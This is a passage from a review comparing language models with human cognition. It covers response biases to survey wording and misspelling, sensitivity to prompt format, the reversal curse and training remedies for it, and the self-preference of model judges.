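- People respond differently to "forbid" than to "not allow", though the two amount to the same thing.
- When the options appear in reverse order, people in written surveys still favour the top of the list.
- Adding "don't know" draws some people away from the middle option.
- Removing the middle option pushes people towards the mild options on either side.

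The other 1,839 pairs changed only the spelling, which was not expected to affect people's answers. One kind of change swapped a pair of interior letters in each longer word. Another shuffled all the letters between a word's first and last. The third replaced a letter with a random one in about a fifth of the words.

The nine models were three sizes of Llama 2, their chat versions, a further fine-tuned Llama 2 called Solar and two versions of GPT-3.5. Each answered every question 50 times at a temperature of 1. Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether the average shift in answers differed from zero, and the table shows how many results were significant. There are 12 spelling comparisons because they applied three spelling changes to four distinct sets of questions.

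| Model | Wording changes with a humanlike shift (of 5) | Spelling changes with any shift (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 1 | 11 |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 1 | 11 |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 3 | 3 |
| Solar | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1 | 2 |

No model matched people on all five wording changes, and every model reacted to spelling on at least one question type. The evidence for Llama-2-70B's sensitivity to spelling is weak, though. The full results list one significant reaction, while the paper's text mentions reactions on three of the five question types.

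The wording results would be easy to misread without the spelling changes. A leading question differs from a neutral one in both meaning and tokens, so a model might lean towards agreement because it responds to social pressure in the wording, or because its answers change whenever the input does. Both kinds of model can show a "human" bias, but only the second should also react when the spelling changes and the meaning doesn't.

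Leading wording moved GPT-3.5 Turbo 5.5 points towards agreement, which looks like a human bias. But shuffling the interior letters of words in the same questions moved it 28.7 points away from agreement, so the smaller shift is weak evidence of how it handles leading questions. Leading wording moved Solar 18.5 points towards agreement, and no spelling change moved it by more than 2.6 points on those questions. Solar's bias does seem to be a response to what the words mean, though these results don't identify the process behind it.

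People who hold an opinion confidently are less easily swayed by wording, so a humanlike model should shift most on the questions where its 50 answers were most divided. Tjuatja and colleagues also tested for this pattern and did not find it in seven of the nine models.

Misspelling had a larger effect on chat models than on their base models in 23 of 29 comparisons, and the effect was 81% larger on average. This may be because post-training makes models favour one answer more strongly. If a base model divides its answers almost evenly between two options, a small disturbance might move it from choosing one option 55% of the time to 45%. If a chat model nearly always gives one answer, a similar disturbance that tips it towards the other can move it from 95% to 5%.

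*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all the chat models it tested were less sensitive to prompt changes than their base models, and that larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. It used science questions with right answers, which may make models less sensitive than opinion questions do. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that Rupprecht and colleagues found in 2025 that models were still significantly sensitive to the rephrasing of survey questions, in ways that mirror human response biases.

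### Colons, capitals and spaces

Layout can have as large an effect as spelling. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of lists while keeping the words the same. For each of 53 classification tasks, they drew ten plausible formats at random and measured the spread:

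$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{accuracy}(p_i) - \min_i \text{accuracy}(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is one of the formats. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for Llama-2-13B was 76 points. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

In one task, a model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype or anti-stereotype. Llama-2-7B scored 4.3% when a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Guessing would give about 25%, so the colons seem to have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

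The effects were also hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues made two small format changes in a row and checked whether accuracy kept moving in the same direction. It did about a third of the time, which is what chance would give. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. If models had picked up a general preference for tidy prompts from human writing, we would expect the effects to be more regular.

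Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers or search the output for an exact string, so they can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. With this scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each written answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. GPT-4.1-mini, judged the same way, averaged 96% with a similarly small deviation.

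This is a good reason to distrust the largest spreads, but an average can stay steady while individual answers change. Human graders checked a sample of the models' answers under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, a model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that the judging model may itself be sensitive to its prompt, citing an experiment in which equivalent templates changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

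*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports part of Hua and colleagues' argument. It collected 140,000 answers from four models and found that their sensitivity to format differed sharply. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether software could extract an answer from the output. A model that answers correctly in the wrong format has failed to follow an instruction, which people also do. This is much less strange than giving a different answer because of a colon in the prompt.

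### What people do with misspelled text

Tjuatja and colleagues did not test their misspelled questions on people. They relied on earlier research by Graham Rawlinson, which was about recognising words, not answering surveys. Assumptions about how people would respond can be wrong. Tjuatja and colleagues recount that Webson and Pavlick had assumed people, unlike models, would do badly when given irrelevant or misleading instructions, then disproved this by testing people.

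Jumbled letters slow human readers down. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had swapped letters. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute. Swaps inside words lowered this to 227, swaps at the ends to 189 and swaps at the beginnings to 163. The students still answered comprehension questions accurately, although half said they had not understood a few words.

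Replaced letters disrupt reading much more than swapped letters. Rayner and colleagues report earlier findings that they at least double reading time, and that they also reduce comprehension unless the new letter is inside the word and looks like the old one. Text with all the interior letters shuffled is also harder to read than text with a single swap. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a British research centre, gives the example "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", which keeps the first and last letters in place but is still difficult to read.

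So two of the three spelling changes in the survey experiment may also affect people. There is good evidence that people can read past the third, a single swap of interior letters. When only that change is counted, seven of the nine models, rather than all nine, shifted their answers on at least one set of questions. The exceptions were Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

Bad spelling can also affect people and models differently. A reader who meets "probelm" can slow down or look again. The models Tjuatja and colleagues tested had to answer with a single token, so any difficulty could only appear in the answer. They also tried letting models reason first and report that it made little difference, though none of these models were trained to reason at length.

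People don't read text as tokens, so the same misspelling disrupts people and models differently. Swapping letters in a word may slow a reader by 11% but replace every token the model would have received for that word. A closer match would disrupt the units that people read by. *Reading without spaces* describes one way to do this, by swapping letters and removing spaces so that readers also have to work out where each word begins. Researchers could increase the damage until people and models had equal trouble with the text, and then compare how much their opinions changed.

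Researchers could also check that people and models have both understood the misspelled question. They could ask each to write it out with the spelling corrected, keep only the questions restored perfectly, and compare the answers with those given to the clean version. If a model's opinions still changed while people's did not, the difference could not come from a failure to read the words. It would lie closer to the judgment itself, and so would be stronger evidence against shared cognition than errors in counting letters are.

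## The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. A language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions about B with "A", even when it can answer questions about A with "B". Researchers call this the reversal curse. It has little to do with how text is split into tokens, so it is more direct evidence of how models handle knowledge than letter-counting errors are.

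In descriptions of the reversal curse, "A is B" is shorthand, since not every statement of that form can be reversed. A mammal need not be a dog, so a model that doesn't reverse "a dog is a mammal" is correct. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore limits the term "reversal curse" to pairs of relations where one follows from the other, as "is the child of" follows from "is the parent of".

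### Invented celebrities

For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) needed facts that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, so they had GPT-4 make up celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on three sets of 30 facts. One set always gave the name first, another always gave the description first, and the third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases per order.

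The table shows how the largest version of GPT-3 did on newly worded questions about facts it had seen in only one order.

| Order in training | Questions in the trained direction | Questions in the reverse direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

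A model could score zero and still have learned something, so Berglund and colleagues also gave it descriptions from the name-first set and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. In one run of the largest model, the average was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one, which makes the correct name about 0.83 times as likely. In another run, the averages were −10.87 and −11.15, which makes it about 1.3 times as likely. None of the 12 runs, across four sizes of GPT-3, showed a statistically significant difference.

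The reversal curse persisted in every variation tested, including different training settings, a Llama model and a larger set of 40,000 documents. It also appeared when documents instructed a model to give a certain answer to a certain question. Llama models later answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the documents had put the question before the answer, but fewer than 7% when the answer had come first.

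Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect using facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise when asked for her son.

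The results for real celebrities are weaker evidence than those for invented ones. The test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, which would create some gap even in a model that was equally good in both directions. GPT-4 may also have failed to answer some questions because it was trained to protect people's privacy. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama base models, which don't have this training, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child. But nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows how often each order occurs in the training text, and people would probably find the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer harder too.

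### The same facts in the prompt

Models can easily reverse a fact that is in their prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact in the prompt and asked for the reverse, every version of GPT-3 scored 100%, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of the two directions. The smallest version has 350 million parameters, and the largest has 500 times as many.

A fairer comparison gives the model the same information through fine-tuning and in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity documents or put the whole set in its prompt, then had it choose among four names for each description. The model was nearly perfect with the documents in its prompt but scored close to zero after fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing.

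A score below chance suggests some cause besides a missing association. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. For the celebrities in the test, the model had always been given the name and trained to produce the description, never the reverse.

This habit doesn't fully explain the failure. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce names from the list at random, so that every name had some chance of coming up. The fine-tuned model still failed to give the right name for a description, even in 16 attempts.

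The reversal curse persists even when a model has learned which relations reverse. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained a small transformer from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities and on the reversed form of 19,800 of those facts. The model could recall the remaining 200 facts in the forward direction, and it could reverse a fact in its prompt, but it scored close to zero when it had to reverse those 200 from memory.

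Fine-tuned models sometimes succeed at reversals when other facts point to the answer. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues built a system of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than chance on its reversals. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also learned that eagles have wings. Related facts could help with real-world reversals in the same way, since few real facts are isolated.

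### Why training leaves out the reverse

The usual explanation is based on the pretraining objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) points out that when A always comes before B in the text, next-token training raises the probability of B given A. The objective doesn't include the probability of A given B, so nothing ensures that this probability rises too.

The reversal curse can occur in a very simple model. Suppose the model is a table with a row for each name and each description, and each row holds the probabilities of what comes next. There are 100 people, and every probability starts at 1%. Training on "name, then description" changes only the rows for names. It can raise the probability of the right description given a name from 1% to 99%, but the probability of the right name given a description stays at 1%.

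The table does contain enough information to answer the reverse question. If all the names and descriptions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{name}\mid\text{description})=\frac{P(\text{description}\mid\text{name})\,P(\text{name})}{P(\text{description})}=\frac{0.99\times 0.01}{0.01}=0.99$$

To use this rule, though, the model would have to look up every name and check which one leads to the description, and a model that only reads the row for the description never does this.

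Real models store facts in shared weights, not in separate entries like a table, so learning a fact in one direction could in principle improve recall in the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that this sharing doesn't help in a simplified network trained only on forward facts. On the reverse question, the network gives the right name exactly the same score as every wrong one. Berglund and colleagues found much the same in GPT-3, where the right name was no more likely than a random one.

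They suggest that the cause in large models is similar. A training step on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would help with questions that might come later, but the step only corrects the prediction of B from A.

### Training that restores the reverse

When training never requires a model to predict A from B, the obvious remedy is to add training that does. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes cutting each text into chunks, such as words or whole names, and training on the chunks in both normal and reverse order. Keeping names whole prevents "Uriah Hawthorne" from becoming "Hawthorne Uriah". On made-up facts, this raised accuracy from 0% to between 70% and 100%. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from each training sentence, including its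 reversal, and added the results to the training data. This brought the fine-tuned Gemini close to the score it reached with all the training sentences in its prompt.

Another remedy is masking, which hides some of the words and trains the model to fill them in. Older models such as BERT, which read the text on both sides of a gap, learned this way. Masking also works for models that read only from left to right, if each training example contains a copy of the sentence with a gap in it, followed by the complete sentence. If the gap replaces A, the model has already read B when it has to produce A.

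Masking might work because the model learns to read in both directions, or because it sometimes has to predict A. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) separated these explanations by masking other parts of the text but never A. The table shows how often the models then answered reverse questions correctly, compared with normal masking. They trained small models from scratch for the simple relations and used BERT and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for the other tests.

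| Test | Fills gaps, reads both ways | Reads left to right, with masked copies | Either model, when A is never masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models answered reverse questions only if training had at some point made them predict A, so reading in both directions was not enough. Even with that training, the model that read both ways did not reliably answer reverse questions about the simple relations unless training sometimes masked B as well.

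These remedies produce the right answers, but mostly by teaching the second direction separately. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) calls such solutions ad hoc for this reason. In the published version, Wang and Sun (2026) present a design that predicts internal representations rather than the next token, and they say it is the first to break the curse without specially arranged data or masking. If this design works in large models, the curse results from how developers currently build language models, not from learning from text as such.

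### How recent models find the answer

The gap is much smaller for real facts in recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asked for the item that came later in the original text, such as the club where Oasis played their first gig. A reverse question gave the club and asked for the band. They counted only facts that a model could complete when given the preceding text of the article. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. When it could reason first, the gap shrank to 2 points.

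These figures show that a user would now encounter the problem much less often than the GPT-4 results suggest, but they aren't evidence that GPT-5 can reverse a fact that appeared in only one order in its training data. Other pages may state the same fact in the opposite order, and nobody controlled for that.

Reasoning can also work around the reversal curse without removing it. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason at length about the facts in its weights, then asked it about the invented celebrities. One question described a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model recalled one name after another, each with its description, and rejected many, including an architect, a hoverboard racer and the first person on Mars, before reaching the right answer. It was in effect doing the search that Bayes' rule requires, and each step went from name to description,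 the direction in which it had learned the facts.

This worked some of the time, whereas fine-tuning alone never did. But the success rate for a single attempt was low, well below the model's rate when the facts were in its prompt. The model sometimes failed to generate the right name, and its checks were not always reliable. The training set had only 120 names, and searching would be much harder among everyone mentioned in a model's pretraining data.

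Multiple-choice questions supply the candidates, so they should make such a search easier. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned several chat models on the invented celebrities and asked for the name that matched a description. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The scores for open questions measure how many words of the right answer appeared in the response.

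| Order in training | Open question | Choice of four names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The model trained on names first almost never produced the right name, but it usually recognised it. Similarly, the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from a list. Both groups conclude that models link the two items in both directions and that the difficulty is in recall.

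That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model that has learned only to recall descriptions from names can still answer a multiple-choice question by recalling the description for each listed name and choosing the one that fits. The results from training with descriptions first support this simpler account. That training taught the model to recall names from descriptions well, yet its multiple-choice score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models began with a name in at least 70% of cases. They seem to start from names even when the description would have led straight to the answer.

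Recall also depends on the form of the prompt, not only its direction. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, note that a model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may give Y after "The capital of X is" but fail after "The capital of X:". They trained one model on facts in five such forms and another on the same facts as plain statements only. Both models then learned new facts as plain statements. They recalled these almost equally well when prompted with statements, but their recall differed greatly with the other forms. Jang and colleagues also found that changing a model's internal state just before the answer could make it recall a fact it had otherwise failed to produce.

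So a wrong answer doesn't always mean that a fact is missing. In this example, however, both prompts supply X and ask for Y, so an improvement doesn't imply that a model given Y could find X.

### Whether people have the same problem

Psychologists have studied the human version of this question by having people learn pairs of unrelated words, such as "table–river", and later recall one word when shown the other. In 1962, Asch and Ebenholtz argued that such associations are symmetric, so that a person who can recall "river" from "table" can equally well recall "table" from "river". In 2002, Kahana found that recall is about equally good in both directions. People who remember a pair in one direction also tend to remember it in the other, as we would expect if they had stored one association rather than two.

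People do have trouble reversing longer sequences. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people found it harder to recall a list in reverse order. In one, changing the visual layout affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely partly on different processes. Someone who wants to know which letter comes before Q may recite "M, N, O, P, Q" to find out. Gemini did something similar when it went through its list of names.

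But the difficulty of reciting the alphabet backwards is at most a partial counterpart to the reversal curse. Reciting a sequence backwards requires many steps in the right order, while the reversal curse affects a single fact. The effects also differ in size. People are slow at the backward alphabet, but their answers are far better than random ones, and Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as the one they found in GPT-3.

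Experiments on stimulus equivalence come closer to testing whether people infer the reverse of something they have learned. A participant learns to choose symbol B after seeing symbol A. The experimenter then shows B and checks whether the participant chooses A, a choice that has never been rewarded. People usually choose A, but most animals do not. Berglund and colleagues also mention research in which primates often failed to reverse a learned association. The reversal curse may therefore be unusual only in comparison with humans.

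None of these experiments matches how the models were trained. In a study of word pairs, participants see both words together and can think about the pair in either direction while they learn it, which is more like having a fact in the prompt than like a training step. They are also usually tested soon afterwards, on a small number of pairs. To match the model experiments, people would have to read name-first sentences about invented celebrities, mixed in with many other sentences, and answer questions in both directions days later. They would probably be worse at giving the name than the description, because names are hard to recall. But it would be very surprising if they scored near zero in one direction and near 100% in the other, given how symmetric recall is for word pairs.

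### What human memory adds

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues explain the difference by comparing two kinds of memory. Training a model on many examples gradually changes its weights, which is good for learning general patterns. People and other animals also have episodic memory, which stores particular experiences for later recall. Someone who has read that Plato taught Aristotle can recall the sentence and work out who Aristotle's teacher was, even if they had never considered the question before. This is like putting the sentence back in a language model's prompt, where the model can easily reverse it.

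The comparison draws on old experiments with rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the right place. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the animals had learned something they had no use for at the time. Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for episodic memory, impairs latent learning in some cases but not others.

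Lampinen and colleagues tested the idea by giving their small transformer a substitute for episodic memory. For each question, they put one relevant training document and several irrelevant ones in its prompt. The model did very well on the 200 reversals it had failed before, but it had to learn from training examples how to use the relevant document. When no training document had contained a fact together with its reverse, the model scored only about 12%, even with the right document in its prompt.

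The experiment shows that a model can use a recalled document, but the researchers found the right document for it, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have done so itself. People often fail at that step too. Calderon and colleagues compare a model's failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person is sure they know something but can't produce it without further effort.

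Episodic memory can't be the only thing that people have and models lack. Rats show latent learning, yet most animals fail the tests of symmetry that people pass. One explanation is that reversing a fact requires both recalling it and inferring the reverse. Current models are good at the inference but poor at recalling the fact without a search tool or a long chain of thought. Many animals may be able to recall the fact but not make the inference. Comparing models with people who have hippocampal damage would be informative. If these people can learn a fact only through long repetition and then can't reverse it, the reversal curse would resemble a failure of damaged human memory.

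### Memory, logic or concepts

A failure of logic is the least plausible explanation. A model with 350 million parameters could reverse facts in its prompt almost perfectly, and the inference is the same wherever the fact comes from. A failure of memory explains much more of the evidence. The models fail when they have to use facts from their weights, the failure follows from what they were trained to predict, and it largely disappears when the original fact is back in the prompt.

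It is harder to say whether models also lack a human-like concept of each fact, meaning a single piece of knowledge they can use to answer questions from either side. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal states of the models that had learned through masking to answer in both directions. If a model had one representation of a fact, its state should be similar whether it was recalling B from A or A from B, but the two states were far apart. The model that read both ways represented a fact and its reverse about as differently as two unrelated facts.

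To test whether a consistent step still linked the two states, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the internal state for each reversed fact from the state for the original. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish these differences from those between separate facts. In the left-to-right model, the classifier couldn't tell reversals from changes to an unrelated fact. In the model that read both ways, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same A. Both models seemed to have stored the two directions as separate entries.

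This is limited evidence against a single concept. The distances came from 20 facts, the largest model had 4 billion parameters, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns. The facts were also new to the models, which learned them from a narrow set of sentences. A model's knowledge of Paris or Aristotle comes from much more varied text and may be better connected. Wang and Sun do think the problem lies with concepts. They see the curse as a case of the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a mind joins separate pieces of information into one thing. On their account, a model may fail to treat the Uriah Hawthorne it reads about and the one it has to name as the same person.

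Changing a fact is a more direct test than comparing internal states. Someone who learns that a different composer wrote a symphony will normally change their answers about both the composer and the symphony. Berglund and colleagues cite Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in a model's weights and found that the edits did not carry over to the other direction. Repeating the experiment on a recent model, with facts it can already recall in both directions, would show whether training on a wide range of text eventually merges the separate entries for each direction into one.

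## Preference for a model's own outputs

Developers often use a language model, called a judge, to grade the writing of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. Sometimes the judge also wrote one of the texts it grades. Many judges show self-preference, a tendency to favour their own text more than its quality warrants.

People also favour what is theirs, so self-preference looks more human than a preference for the letter A. But researchers usually hide which model wrote each output, and the model judging them has no memory of writing any, so it isn't obvious what it could be responding to.

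### How researchers test a judge

In the usual test, a model reads two texts, one it wrote and one by another model or a person, and chooses the better one. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) applied this test to news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized 1,000 articles from each of two collections that came with human-written summaries. Each model then judged pairs of summaries of the same article.

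Panickssery and colleagues showed each judge every pair of summaries in both orders, to cancel out position bias, and averaged the probabilities that the judge gave its own summary. A judge that gives its summary 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second scores 0.7. That score alone doesn't prove bias, since the judge's summary may be better. But if two judges agreed about quality, their scores on the same pairs would add up to 1. If GPT-4 scored 0.7 against GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6 against GPT-4, the total would be 1.3. The researchers found totals above 1 for every pair of models.

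Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. The researchers measured it by showing the judge the same pairs of summaries and asking which one it had written. "Self" here means only the same underlying model and does not assume that the model has any notion of itself, so a model could prefer its own text without recognising it.

### Recognition and preference

All three models recognised their own summaries more often than chance. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 73.5%, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. Fine-tuning on pairs from 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, while other fine-tuning lowered it. Across all these versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition.

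Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Models fine-tuned to recognise their own summaries and models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers found no sign that recognition training had made the models write better summaries, which could also have explained the preference. In another test, they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as theirs. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

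At least two other explanations fit the linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. Recognition training rewarded a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, and the quality test also presented pairs, so the model may have kept choosing its own. Or a model may answer the recognition question by choosing the text it thinks is better, which would link the two scores even if it couldn't recognise its own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models did this.

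Later tests found much weaker evidence that models recognise their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5, to choose from a list the author of each of 1,000 texts that the same ten models had written. They were right 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the texts were about 500 words long, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model. In their reasoning, the models often associated high-quality text with those names, so here too they seem to have judged quality rather than recognised the author.

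This test is harder than choosing between two texts, and it depends on whether the model has learned its own name. In one case GPT-5 ruled out the option "GPT-5" because it treated that model as unreleased. A model may also contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activations to separate their own news summaries from human ones, and found a usable signal in nearly every layer. Newer models may also answer more accurately. If the finding in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) holds, the result from Bai and colleagues is a poor guide to current models.

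### Whether the judge's own text is better

A strong model may prefer its own text because that text is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematical, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. In pairs where exactly one response was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own response to a maths problem, that response was correct about 97% of the time.

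However, when its own response was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured it 86% of the time, a pattern Chen and colleagues call harmful self-preference. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more prone to harmful self-preference on maths and factual questions, and that writing a long chain of thought before the verdict reduced it.

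When a question has no checkable answer, researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of outside models. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) uses human votes on pairs of chatbot responses. When people preferred GPT-4's response to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's response, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which had a slight bias against themselves.

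Better writing explains much of the raw preference, but not all of it. The rest could still have little to do with authorship. A model that solved a problem incorrectly will probably make the same mistake when it judges answers to that problem, and might choose the same wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

### Whether it is more predictable

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text they find predictable. They measured this by perplexity, which is calculated from the log-probability of a text with $n$ tokens:

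$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{n}\log P(t_1,\dots,t_n)\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by selecting tokens to which it assigned high probability.

One study grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and compared the choices of language-model judges with people's. Most of the judges favoured the more predictable response, and more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges also chose their own responses about as often as other models' responses. If this is right, self-preference is a side effect of a general preference for predictable text, and a judge should favour another writer's text just as much when it is equally predictable.

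Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. Later results also suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between perplexity and a judge's preference.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared judges' own outputs with other outputs of similar perplexity, meaning they were about equally predictable to the judge. They divided how often a judge passed its own work when it had failed a requirement by how often it did so for unrelated models' work. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on programming problems, 1.03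 on medical conversations and 0.94 on simple instructions such as "no commas". They could not make a reliable comparison at higher perplexities because few of a judge's own outputs were in that range.

### A control for guessing

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They start with a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and have the judge vote again. The self-preference on that question is the difference:

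$$d(x)=P_{\text{own}}(x)-P_{\text{other}}(x)$$

Here $P_{\text{own}}(x)$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer to question $x$ over the reference model's right answer, and $P_{\text{other}}(x)$ is the probability that it votes for another model's wrong answer over the same right answer. If several other models got the question wrong, $P_{\text{other}}(x)$ is the average over them. The final score is the average difference between the two probabilities across questions.

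The table shows two judges on the MMLU exam questions. The middle column follows from the published figures in the other two.

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |

Llama-3.3-70B often accepted other models' wrong answers, but it accepted its own much more often, so some self-preference remained after the control. Llama-3.2-3B accepted its own wrong answers less often than other models'. Without the control, it would have appeared to favour itself on nearly a fifth of the questions it got wrong.

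Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, using 16 models and nine sets of questions. On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own work.

The control's effect varied widely around this average. On MMLU, it removed 64% of the measured bias for Llama-3.3-70B and 167% for Llama-3.2-3B, whose score fell below zero. Self-preference remained most consistently in Qwen2.5 models, and larger models generally kept more of it than smaller ones. The original finding about news summaries did not hold up under the control. GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for the worse summary in a pair when it had written that summary than when another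 model had. This result is less certain than those for exam questions because GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and GPT-4 had written only 163 of those.

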